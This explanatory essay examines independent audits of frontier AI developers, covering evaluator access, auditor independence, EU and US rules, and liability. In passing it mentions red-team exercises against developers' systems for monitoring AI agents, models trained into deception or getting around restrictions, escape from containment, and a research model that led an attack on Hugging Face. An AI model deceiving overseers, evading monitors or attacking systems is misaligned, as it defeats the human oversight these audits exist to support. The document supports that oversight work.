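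Apollo Research describes two ways auditors could access a model's internals. They could examine the weights in a secure environment, or use technology that runs their analysis without letting them copy the model. In the second case, the auditor writes a program, the developer's computers run it in a sealed environment, and only the results come out. Suitable hardware can also produce a signed record of which program ran on which file, which helps the auditor confirm that the developer did not substitute a safer model.

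Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators also have confidential material to protect, namely their unpublished test questions. A developer that saw the questions could train its next model on them, and the model would score well without being any safer. A sealed environment can keep the questions hidden from the developer and the model's weights hidden from the evaluator. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) also discuss safeguards for both sides in remote evaluations.

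These methods suit questions that an auditor can write as a program in advance. They don't help much in finding out why a committee approved a release, which requires reading messages and talking to people. Anthropic's arrangement with METR deals with this more simply by having the evaluators work on company equipment, which gives Anthropic more control over where its data goes.

As a precaution, METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename even within METR.

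The developers' concern is nevertheless reasonable. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from the first half of the year. In March attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes neither group obtained sensitive information, but it considered both near-misses and increased its spending on security. An organisation that holds the secrets of several competing developers will attract more such attempts.

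Better security makes it safer for a developer to let an auditor in, but it doesn't settle what the auditor may publish. Apollo Research proposes that an independent party review the sensitive material and report only its conclusion. Readers then have to trust the reviewer, and they would have more reason to do so if a second team had the same access. The AI Evaluator Forum letter asks developers to give several organisations access and let them say publicly where they disagree.

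### Access or auditors?

In 2024, people from Anthropic and METR gave different explanations online for the lack of outside audits. An Anthropic employee wrote that they knew of no third party able to do one, and cited METR's statement that it was not an auditor. A critic replied that METR had wanted to try but had lacked access and the freedom to publish. A METR employee also thought developers' reluctance to share information was a bigger obstacle than METR's capacity or expertise, especially for less demanding work, such as having one person from METR observe a developer's processes.

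Events since then mostly support METR's side. METR's *Updates* lists two exercises from 2026. In March METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents. In October it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had done the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new weaknesses, so one or two outsiders could evidently do useful work as soon as a developer let them in.

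Money has become less of a constraint too. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Skilled people are harder to hire quickly. Gyges argued in September that METR did not have enough staff to be a real check on Anthropic, and since then METR has also agreed to work inside OpenAI. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research took about 27 person-weeks to answer one question approximately. A continuous audit of everything a frontier developer does would need many more people.

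Apollo Research accepts that outsiders can't match a developer's knowledge of its own training runs, but argues that they can gather specialists in deceptive AI behaviour and spread the work across several developers. This is efficient only if many developers take part, because occasional invitations from one company would not keep such a team employed.

The Anthropic employee therefore had a point about capacity, which has become more important as access has improved. But developers can still withdraw that access, however many people METR hires. Bot Mutiny reports that METR itself acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

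## The standards a developer would be audited against

An auditor with full access to a company's logs and staff still needs a standard to compare the evidence with. The obvious choice is the developer's own safety framework. An audit against that framework can show that the developer followed it, but not that the framework is adequate. For example, a company could pass by promising to test every model for one hour before release and then doing so.

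The developer can also change the framework. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, so an auditor who checked its compliance in January and again in March could have given a clean opinion both times, even though the promises were different. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditing needs a meaningful set of standards that companies have strong incentives to meet, and warn that it could otherwise become a checkbox exercise.

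### Outcomes, performance and process

An outcome standard limits the harm or risk itself. American nuclear regulators, for example, aim to keep the chance of severe damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 per year. This kind of limit addresses what the public cares about and lets engineers decide how to meet it.

A company's record is weak evidence of its risk of rare disasters. Suppose an AI developer has to keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe below 1 in 10,000, and the true chance is 1 in 100. The developer would have about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one (0.99¹⁰). It would need about 30,000 years without a catastrophe to show from its record alone, with 95% confidence, that it met the limit. The developer therefore has to estimate the risk, and it can get a low estimate by leaving out whatever is hardest to estimate.

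A performance standard sets a pass mark for a safeguard, for example that a filter must block 95% of 1,000 dangerous requests. Two auditors who run the same test should get nearly the same result. But a company can train its filter on the test requests, or press for easy ones. Suppose the filter blocks 99% of 900 easy requests but only 60% of 100 hard ones. It passes with 951 blocked, although 40% of the hard requests, the kind a skilled attacker would send, get through.

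A process standard governs how a company makes and records decisions. It might require two named executives to read the safety team's report and sign a written decision before each release. An auditor can easily check the signatures and dates. But the executives can sign without reading the report, or read all of it and still make a bad decision. The company can also avoid the rule by calling a launch to 10,000 customers a "preview".

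Together, these standards would be harder to game than any one alone. So far, legislators have relied mostly on process standards.

### The European code

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to test them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

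The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how a developer can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show that it complies in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Developers that sign the safety chapter write their own frameworks, define levels of risk and state which levels they will accept. They send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the market. They agree to have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless the model is similar to or safer than one that has already been through the process, or the developer searched early and found nobody suitable. After release, they have to give some outside evaluators free access to the model, including its written reasoning and a version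 with few safeguards.

The code goes further on outside testing than most rules elsewhere, but it doesn't require an audit of the company. The exception for developers that can't find an evaluator is understandable while there are so few evaluators, but a company that would rather not be tested has little reason to search hard for one.

The Commission has much stronger powers than an evaluator. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It could also conclude that a developer had followed its own framework but accepted too much risk.

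### The American state laws

California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026. It applies to developers of models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its requirements apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new model. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the law doesn't require developers to hire an auditor.

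New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law. Large developers will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days in most cases. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, advocates had pushed for audits in both states, but neither final law requires them.

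On July 6, 2026, the governor of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). Large developers will have to retain an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from relying on developers' own documents to independent verification.

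| Rules | Who they cover | When they apply | Maximum penalty | Outside assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of models with systemic risk | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | The code usually requires outside model tests |
| California, SB 53 | Mainly frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | January 2026 | $1 million per violation | Not required |
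| New York, RAISE Act | Mainly frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Not required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | January 2027, audits from January 2028 | Fines, with a separate limit for repeat violations | Annual independent audit |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that Illinois and the other two states have in effect set a national standard, because developers will offer the same advanced models there as in the rest of the country. MultiState points out that the delay until 2028 gives auditors about a year and a half to build expertise.

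But the Illinois law leaves much of the original problem in place because developers still write their own frameworks. An auditor who finds full compliance may only be confirming that the company followed a weak plan. The law does give developers more reason to keep their promises, because the state's attorney general can enforce it.

An audit would also depend on which models the framework covers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for the Californian and European rules, applies its risk process to models released outside the company. It applies that process to internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. An auditor using this framework would first have to decide whether it covers a research model like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face.

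### What an ISO certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews that an organisation uses to manage its AI. A certification body checks that the system exists and operates, then issues a certificate that usually lasts three years, with yearly follow-up visits. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate. OpenAI says in its governance framework only that ISO 42001 is among the standards that inform its approach, which doesn't mean that OpenAI meets the standard.

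A certificate of this kind gives little information about how dangerous a particular model is. The standard contains no list of dangerous abilities, no pass mark for a filter and no limit on the risk of catastrophe. Each organisation sets its own criteria for risk and chooses which activities the certificate covers. A firm that uses AI to sort job applications can hold the same certificate as a developer whose model might help someone make a biological weapon, and the certifier might never have tested either model.

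The certificate can still help an auditor, since a company that records who is responsible for each decision is easier to examine. A certifier could have confirmed in spring 2026 that OpenAI had a procedure for handling alerts, but that would not have shown that staff would let a dangerous test continue in June.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main AI safety bill before the US Congress addresses the weakness of auditing a company against its own promises. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it in September as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

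The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) provides for two checks, one of which would require large developers to hire an independent auditor each year to examine whether they had followed their published frameworks. "Large" means revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years.

The largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in development spending over the same period, would also need ongoing assessment by a licensed verifier. The verifier would judge whether the company's framework, governance and safeguards were adequate, for internal use as well as released models, and would report at least every six months. A company could pass its compliance audit and still receive a report that its framework was too weak.

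The verifier needs a definition of adequate safeguards. Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This outcome standard is loose. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits but carries a 1% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so on the simplest reading the model passes. Many people would reject that trade-off, especially if investors and customers got most of the benefits while everyone shared the danger.

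Verifiers could also differ widely from one another in how they estimate both sides of the comparison. The Commerce Department could reduce these differences by setting minimum requirements for frameworks and assessments, which the bill requires it to do within 180 days of enactment. But the largest developers would not need a verifier until a year after the department licensed the first one. If the department used all 180 days to write its rules, the first assessments might not begin until about eighteen months after the bill became law.

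### Anthropic's draft

In June 2026, Anthropic called on Congress to require independent safety tests for the most powerful models. Quartz (2026) reported that the company also wanted the government to have legal authority to block or delay dangerous releases. In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the bill's terms, and Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) compares them with the FRONTIER Act.

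| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders check | Compliance with the framework and, at the largest developers, whether it is adequate | The developer and its models, for catastrophic risk |
| Who may check | An independent auditor; for adequacy, a licensed verifier | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
| Who sets standards | The Commerce Department, which also approves verifiers' methods | No agency has power to set them |
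| Warning the government | Within 72 hours of deciding that the danger is imminent | Within 72 hours of finishing the assessment |
| Who can stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

Both texts set the same threshold of harm, which is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. Both also require the danger to be imminent before the government can step in. Bot Mutiny notes that none of the incidents reported over the summer appears to have reached that scale. Officials could act before the harm happened, but not on a lesser danger. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier's finding that safeguards were inadequate would not by itself allow the Secretary to issue an emergency order.

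The difference in the 72-hour rule could delay a warning by weeks. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier who found an imminent danger in the second week of a ten-week assessment would have three days to report it. Under Anthropic's draft, as Politico described it, the report would be due three days after the assessment ended.

The procedures for stopping a model differ even more. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue a provisional order before any court had considered the case. The provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order could follow for 90 days at a time. A developer could ask the department for a quick hearing, but in most cases could not challenge the order in court until it became final. Breaking an order could cost the developer $10 million a day.

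Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge before it could block a model. Hashim reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

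Critics also feared that evaluators would lower their standards to win business. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that without licensing they would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Nat Purser of AVERI, the institute Miles Brundage founded, argued that a federal law replacing state safety laws should at least allow the rules to change over time. Both bills would replace much of what the states have enacted, including the Illinois audit requirement. Under Anthropic's draft, only Congress could then strengthen the federal standards.

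Anthropic told Politico that these were "sensible policies" it had promoted since June. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a longer reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team. Cimino wrote that Anthropic had shared the draft with a few congressional offices that wanted to see its ideas written as a bill. He added that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic would like to become law, partly because some proposals were too new. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the draft's section on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

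Mowshowitz was not satisfied. He argued that a company circulates a bill to show what it wants, so the draft was a sign that Anthropic would accept a weak compromise.

Anthropic's concern about officials acting alone is reasonable. The export controls on its models in June followed what Politico called a "whirlwind series of phone calls". A judge could prevent an arbitrary order. But the FRONTIER Act also limits officials. It requires written reasons, puts time limits on orders, and bars the rest of the federal government from stopping a model on the same grounds. Under the Act, a developer could be held to a mistaken order for several weeks, while Anthropic's draft leaves the public exposed until a judge rules. For a danger on the scale both bills describe, the FRONTIER Act has the better default. Hashim, though sharply critical of Anthropic's draft, considers it stronger than the FRONTIER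 Act on company security, models escaping containment, and automated AI research.

### What OpenAI and Apollo want from an assessment

Developers and evaluators have been writing their own principles while legislators debate. OpenAI published its priorities for outside assessments in September 2026. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that these priorities begin with a safety claim, a specific statement about a model that evidence can test. A developer combines such claims into a safety case, a structured argument that the developer adequately manages the risks of an activity. The safety case must state its assumptions, its uncertainties and the remaining risk.

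OpenAI wants several assessors to examine different parts of these cases, from training to release. They would ask whether the evidence supports the argument, whether staff followed the conditions in it, and whether training rewarded a model for deception or for getting around restrictions. They would also test safeguards with "grey box" access, which gives them more information about the system than a customer has, but not all of it.

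Apollo Research proposes starting from the training run. Its assessors would look at saved versions of the model, the tasks it practised on, what it did in them and which actions earned a reward. They would also examine how the developer responded to warning signs. This approach is more likely than OpenAI's to find a problem that the developer left out, although OpenAI's usefully makes the developer commit to an argument that others can attack. Apollo's approach requires much more confidential material, and the assessor has to decide what counts as a warning sign without an agreed list.

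OpenAI's principles and Apollo Research's norms also differ on publication. OpenAI's principles give a developer time to fix problems before an assessor publishes, and allow it to request redactions. The delay makes sense when a finding would help attackers, but less sense when the finding concerns a past decision, which can't be fixed. Apollo's norms concern the evaluator's own conduct. Apollo refuses work that would lead it to misrepresent its results, excludes staff who have a financial interest in the company under evaluation, and limits sensitive information to as few people as practical. It also withholds research that could be dangerous if misused. These norms make the evaluator responsible for what it publishes, though its contract may still give the developer a say.

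OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* also says assessments should disclose which system the assessor tested, the tools and surrounding software it had, how the assessor drew out its abilities, what resources were available, and how the assessor checked the results. Such a rule would make results easier to compare, though it wouldn't set a pass mark. A reader could tell, for example, that two testers got different answers because one gave the model internet access.

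### Is the science ready for fixed standards?

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act mostly oppose writing detailed tests into law. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead, so that their methods can change as models improve. Fathom, the organisation that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, makes the same argument. It wants one public standard for catastrophic risk and competing verifiers who are free to improve their tests.

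Recent history supports them, since Anthropic's models have become too capable for most of its quick biology tests. A law that had fixed those tests in 2023 would now flag nearly every leading model without showing which ones could really help an attacker.

Some researchers doubt that any current test can support a legal standard. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists assumptions that the tests depend on and that developers often can't justify. One is that the testers have thought of every important way a model could cause harm. Another is that a model's score on a substitute task, such as answering questions about a virus, predicts what it could help someone do in a laboratory. A third is that the testers drew out the model's full abilities. Cotra's objection to the word "audit" rests on similar doubts.

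But weak science isn't necessarily a reason for lenient rules. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers state and defend their assumptions, and to halt development if they can't. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article by a Fathom author, draws a milder conclusion from the same problem. It says that measurement is nowhere near what serious oversight needs, and recommends licensed verifiers. Competition among verifiers may improve the science, but licensing them doesn't supply the methods that have yet to be invented.

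Those who want firmer standards worry that if each verifier chooses its own tests in the meantime, a developer can hire the one whose tests it expects to pass. Two verifiers could also reach opposite conclusions about the same model without either breaking a rule. A fixed test may be crude, but a company can't negotiate its terms. Some common methods are starting to appear. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes, published guidance on automated tests of language models, including how to define a test's purpose and how to choose a test.

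The two sides are partly talking about different standards. Legislators could already set many process rules, such as requiring developers to keep a complete list of models, record who approved each release, and tell auditors about internal systems, because none of these depends on knowing how to measure a hidden goal. Performance tests go out of date quickly, so a rule that names one should include an expiry date and require some of the test questions to be kept secret.

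Setting an acceptable level of risk is a political choice as well as a scientific one. Congress could decide now that a yearly chance of catastrophe above 1 in 1,000 is too high, even though no auditor could yet show whether a developer had stayed below it.

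## Who audits the auditors, and what follows from a bad finding

An auditor who finds that a developer has failed a clear standard may still have reasons to stay quiet. The developer might be paying the auditor or be able to withdraw the invitation to audit. If the auditor does report the failure, someone with authority over the developer still has to act on it.

### What makes an auditor independent

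Independence has several parts, and an auditor can have some of them without the others.

A company that chooses its auditor can choose a lenient one or none. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 25% for outside replication of its tests because the developer promised to work with third parties only if it judged that a release warranted it.

A company that pays its auditor can stop paying, and one that doesn't pay may still be able to end some or all of the work, as Anthropic did when it dropped one part of METR's assessment of its research. Even an auditor whom no company can hire or dismiss may be lenient toward a firm that employs a close friend or might offer them a job.

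### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how much these arrangements matter comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that required highly polluting factories to have a private firm audit their emissions every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who sent the readings to the state regulator.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with the regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. Plants in one group kept hiring their own auditors. In the other, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. A separate team remeasured some of the chimneys soon after the auditor's visit. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings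 were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), but the researchers' measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as would be expected if auditors were falsifying them. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Pollution also fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation, mostly because the worst polluters cut their emissions.

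Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one. Their staff and equipment were the same, so the difference must have come from the incentives.

A simple model shows why. Suppose an honest report would cost an auditor future business worth V, re-checks catch a share q of false reports, and the penalty for each one caught is P. A purely selfish auditor will report honestly only if:

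q × P > V

If V is $2 million and re-checks catch 20% of false reports, the penalty has to exceed $10 million. If someone else assigns and pays the auditors, they lose no business by reporting honestly, so V falls to almost nothing and a small penalty is enough. The experiment changed assignment, payment and checking together, so it can't show which had the largest effect.

Re-checks would work well for some AI audits. A second team could send the same requests to a filter or search the same logs for gaps. A judgement about a model's hidden goals would be harder to check, because two honest experts might disagree about what the evidence means.

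Random assignment would be harder for frontier AI developers than it was in Gujarat, which had hundreds of plants and many audit firms. Only a few organisations can assess a frontier developer, and each developer will want to vet the people it lets in. A regulator could still choose the auditor at random from a short list of teams that had passed a security check.

The Gujarat regulator could also close plants, so owners had reason to cut emissions once it began receiving honest readings. Better audits might change much less at an AI developer that nobody can penalise.

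Central payment would not make METR more independent of Anthropic, since METR takes no fee. METR gets access from Anthropic, so V in the formula would be the value of being let in again next year. To remove that pressure, someone would have to give METR a right of access that Anthropic couldn't withdraw.

### What changed after Enron

American accountants had a similar problem with their clients. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for consulting and other services. Enron had hidden large debts in partnerships, and it went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen's staff had destroyed documents about the audit, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but Andersen had already lost its clients and collapsed.

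Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. A committee of independent directors now has to hire and oversee a listed company's auditor, a job that executives had often done. Auditors may not sell most consulting to companies they audit. The partner in charge has to hand over the audit after five years, and members of the audit team have to wait a year before taking a top financial job with the client.

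The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can fine them or bar them from auditing listed companies. A compulsory levy, mostly on listed companies, funds the board.

Companies still pay their own auditors, with mixed results. In 46% of the audits from 2023 that inspectors at the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion, and the figure fell to 39% the next year. Inspectors pick many of these audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. The board has also had a scandal of its own, in which the accounting firm KPMG hired board staff and used confidential information to learn which of its audits the inspectors would examine. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

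In *The Launch of AVERI*, Miles Brundage describes the "PCAOB-for-AI" he would like, which could pay better salaries than the government, fine auditors and withdraw their accreditation. His institute, AVERI, intends to press for better audits in the meantime but has no formal powers.

AVERI's own funding shows how hard it would be to staff such a body with people who have no ties to the industry. Its donors include current and former employees of frontier developers, although no donor provides more than half of its money. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered it free use of their models. AVERI discloses all this, but an official overseer would need a rule on whether its staff could accept such gifts.

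### The case against METR

On September 16, 2026, days after Dario Amodei named METR as a possible embedded evaluator, Gyges argued that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic, partly because of personal ties. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with staff from some of those companies. Gyges pointed out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

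The financial ties are less direct. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving once funded the organisation that METR split off from. According to Gyges, METR has mostly cut that tie, but its latest funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had paid for. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving meant the money for METR all along, but concedes that there is no proof.

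METR refuses cash from developers but accepts free computing credits for research. Gyges objects that these are worth millions of dollars. The objection has some force, but how much depends on what METR uses the credits for. An evaluator has to run a model to test it, and credits that cover only that expense leave the evaluator no richer. Credits for the evaluator's other research are closer to a donation, and a developer could stop them after a bad report.

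Gyges also doubted that an organisation of about 35 people could keep track of a company with thousands of employees. METR has since shown that a small team can answer a narrow question, but the objection still applies to any claim that METR monitors Anthropic as a whole.

METR answers part of the charge in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, where it says it had not meant to claim that it provided meaningful oversight. METR also publishes the facts that its critics use against it. In its Frontier Risk Report, it admitted that its working relationships with developers had influenced what it objected to and what it left out. An evaluator trying to look more independent than it was would be unlikely to volunteer this.

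With about $71 million in commitments, METR could also survive without any developer's help.

Anthropic wrote in October that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR appears to meet the financial conditions, apart from the credits. The operational condition is harder to meet, because METR's work inside Anthropic relies on Anthropic's offices, equipment and permission. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, and an evaluator that needs permission to return is in a weak position to refuse such demands.

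METR's published work gives some evidence of independence. In it, METR questioned Anthropic's survey count and the company's description of how much AI was speeding up its research. But METR has agreed in each of its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports that the risk was low or very low, which may be because the risk really was low. In Gujarat, the researchers could tell honest auditors from dishonest ones only by measuring the same chimneys again, and nobody has yet repeated any of METR's assessments with the same access.

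### Rules that evaluators wrote for themselves

Evaluators have tried to answer such criticism with a common standard, AEF-1. The AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, published it in December 2025 (Transluce's *Governance* lists both). AVERI staff helped write it. AEF-1 is therefore also self-regulation, by evaluators rather than developers.

Under AEF-1, a developer may not have organisational or financial control over the organisation that evaluates it. The evaluator must disclose possible conflicts of interest and complete a checklist, which includes, for example, whether anyone on the team also works for the developer or a direct competitor. METR used the checklist for its Frontier Risk Report, and Transluce will use the standard to document its conditions at OpenAI.

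*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) found several gaps in the checklist. The checklist's question about employment covers only people who work for the evaluator and the developer at the same time. One member of METR's team on the November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed the talks but could still answer "No" on the checklist. The checklist also did not reveal that someone who had recently left OpenAI worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI.

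Conflict-of-interest rules in other fields cover past ties as well as current ones. Bak-Coleman notes that the journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous four years as relevant. American heart specialists who write treatment guidelines also have to count ties to competitors of the company whose product they are judging. They may discuss recommendations that those ties affect, but not vote on them.

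AEF-1 allows a competitor of the company being assessed to own shares in the evaluator, as long as the evaluator discloses it. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman found no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. But if Anthropic still holds the shares, OpenAI's main competitor partly owns one of OpenAI's assessors.

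Disclosing the job talks did some good, since it let a critic find them, but readers can't tell how the talks affected the assessment. It would be simpler for an evaluator to leave the team as soon as talks begin, as American officials must when they negotiate for a job with a company their work affects. Brundage calls AEF-1 an early "bronze standard" and wants a stricter, more detailed one.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 can't stop developers from using future access to influence current work. No standard written by evaluators could do that, because evaluators can't require a company to let them back in. Legislators could require it, and CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits.

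### Cooling-off periods, pooled money and licences

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose all their financial relationships and to work on standard terms, so that a company can't shop around for the most favourable contract. They also propose a cooling-off period for people who move between auditors and developers in either direction. The field is small, though, and many of the people best able to spot a problem in OpenAI's training learned how at OpenAI. A two-year ban would keep them away from the work they know best. A narrower rule could let them audit other developers during that time.

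Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund, so that an auditor's income doesn't depend on its client's goodwill. Philanthropy has paid for much of this work so far, but the plan describes that funding as too unpredictable and too small. It suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, start the fund. That would be a sensible way to raise money quickly, but if the association also decided which evaluators received the money, the companies would still be jointly choosing their own auditors.

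The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) instead proposes that an independent body both accredit and fund evaluators. This is closer to the system that worked in Gujarat. The body would have considerable power, because evaluators that lost their accreditation would also lose their income, so they would need a way to appeal its decisions.

All of these plans could accept industry money. American banks pay fees to the agency that supervises most of the largest banks, and listed companies pay for the PCAOB. Neither group can withhold the money after a bad inspection.

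### Who receives a bad report, and who must act

The OpenAI Foundation committee that will receive Transluce's complete findings can require safety measures, including halting a model's release. The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained a commitment to this authority when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. But the terms that Transluce has published do not oblige the committee to respond to a finding.

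Anthropic can't veto METR's public reports, but it doesn't have to act on them. Albert Ziegler leads AI work at XBOW, a security company that tests developers' unreleased models. 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese news report based on CNBC's interviews, relays his view that evaluators can't veto a release. They can make sure that a company knows about a risk before it decides. This is useful because an executive who goes ahead after a written warning will find it hard to claim later that nobody knew.

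Accountants have a stronger position. American securities regulators normally refuse to accept accounts with an adverse opinion, so a company that receives one has trouble selling shares. If an auditor finds a likely illegal act that affects the accounts and the executives don't deal with it, the law requires the auditor to report it to the board, which then has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission. If the board doesn't, the auditor must inform the commission directly.

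An AI audit could follow the same steps. If an auditor found that a developer had switched off a monitor its framework required, the executives would have a fixed time to turn it back on. If they didn't, the auditor would go to the board and then to a regulator. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to boards and executives, and in some cases to regulators. The main bills before Congress concentrate on imminent catastrophes, and a monitor that is off for a month might never count as one.

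Someone would also need the power to make the developer comply. The European Commission can already order a developer to withdraw a model. No general US law gives an agency that power over a dangerous model, although the government used export controls against Anthropic in June.

### When the audit is wrong

An auditor can also miss a serious danger and give a clean opinion. Lawyers have argued for a century about who may sue when that happens. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a company had lent money to a rubber importer in reliance on false accounts that accountants had certified. New York's highest court held that lenders who had no contract with the accountants could sue them for fraud but not for mere carelessness. It feared that one mistake would otherwise expose a firm to unlimited claims from strangers. But two years later Congress made auditors liable to buyers of newly issued shares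 for false accounts in the offer documents, unless the auditors can show that they investigated reasonably.

The French company PIP, which filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years, offers a closer parallel to AI safety. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before TÜV's inspectors arrived. TÜV argued that its job was to check the system and that it had no duty to test the implants. In 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test products, but had to investigate if they saw signs of a problem. A Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent in 2021. An AI auditor who checks only a developer's procedures could make the same defence.

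The purpose of holding auditors liable would be to make them careful. Liability could not compensate the victims of an AI catastrophe, since the bills in Congress start at $1 billion in damage, about fourteen times the commitments METR has raised. If METR could lose everything over a danger that no known test would have found, it would probably stop giving conclusions or qualify them so heavily that nobody could use them. A sensible rule would hold auditors liable for skipping checks they said they had made and for ignoring obvious warnings, but would excuse honest errors in a young science. It would also punish developers that mislead their auditors, as Sarbanes-Oxley punishes company executives who do so.

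Auditors also need protection from developers. The AI Evaluator Forum letter calls for companies not to retaliate over unflattering findings, including through lawsuits, and for evaluators to have funding that continues after such findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends including legal protections in the agreement before an assessment starts.

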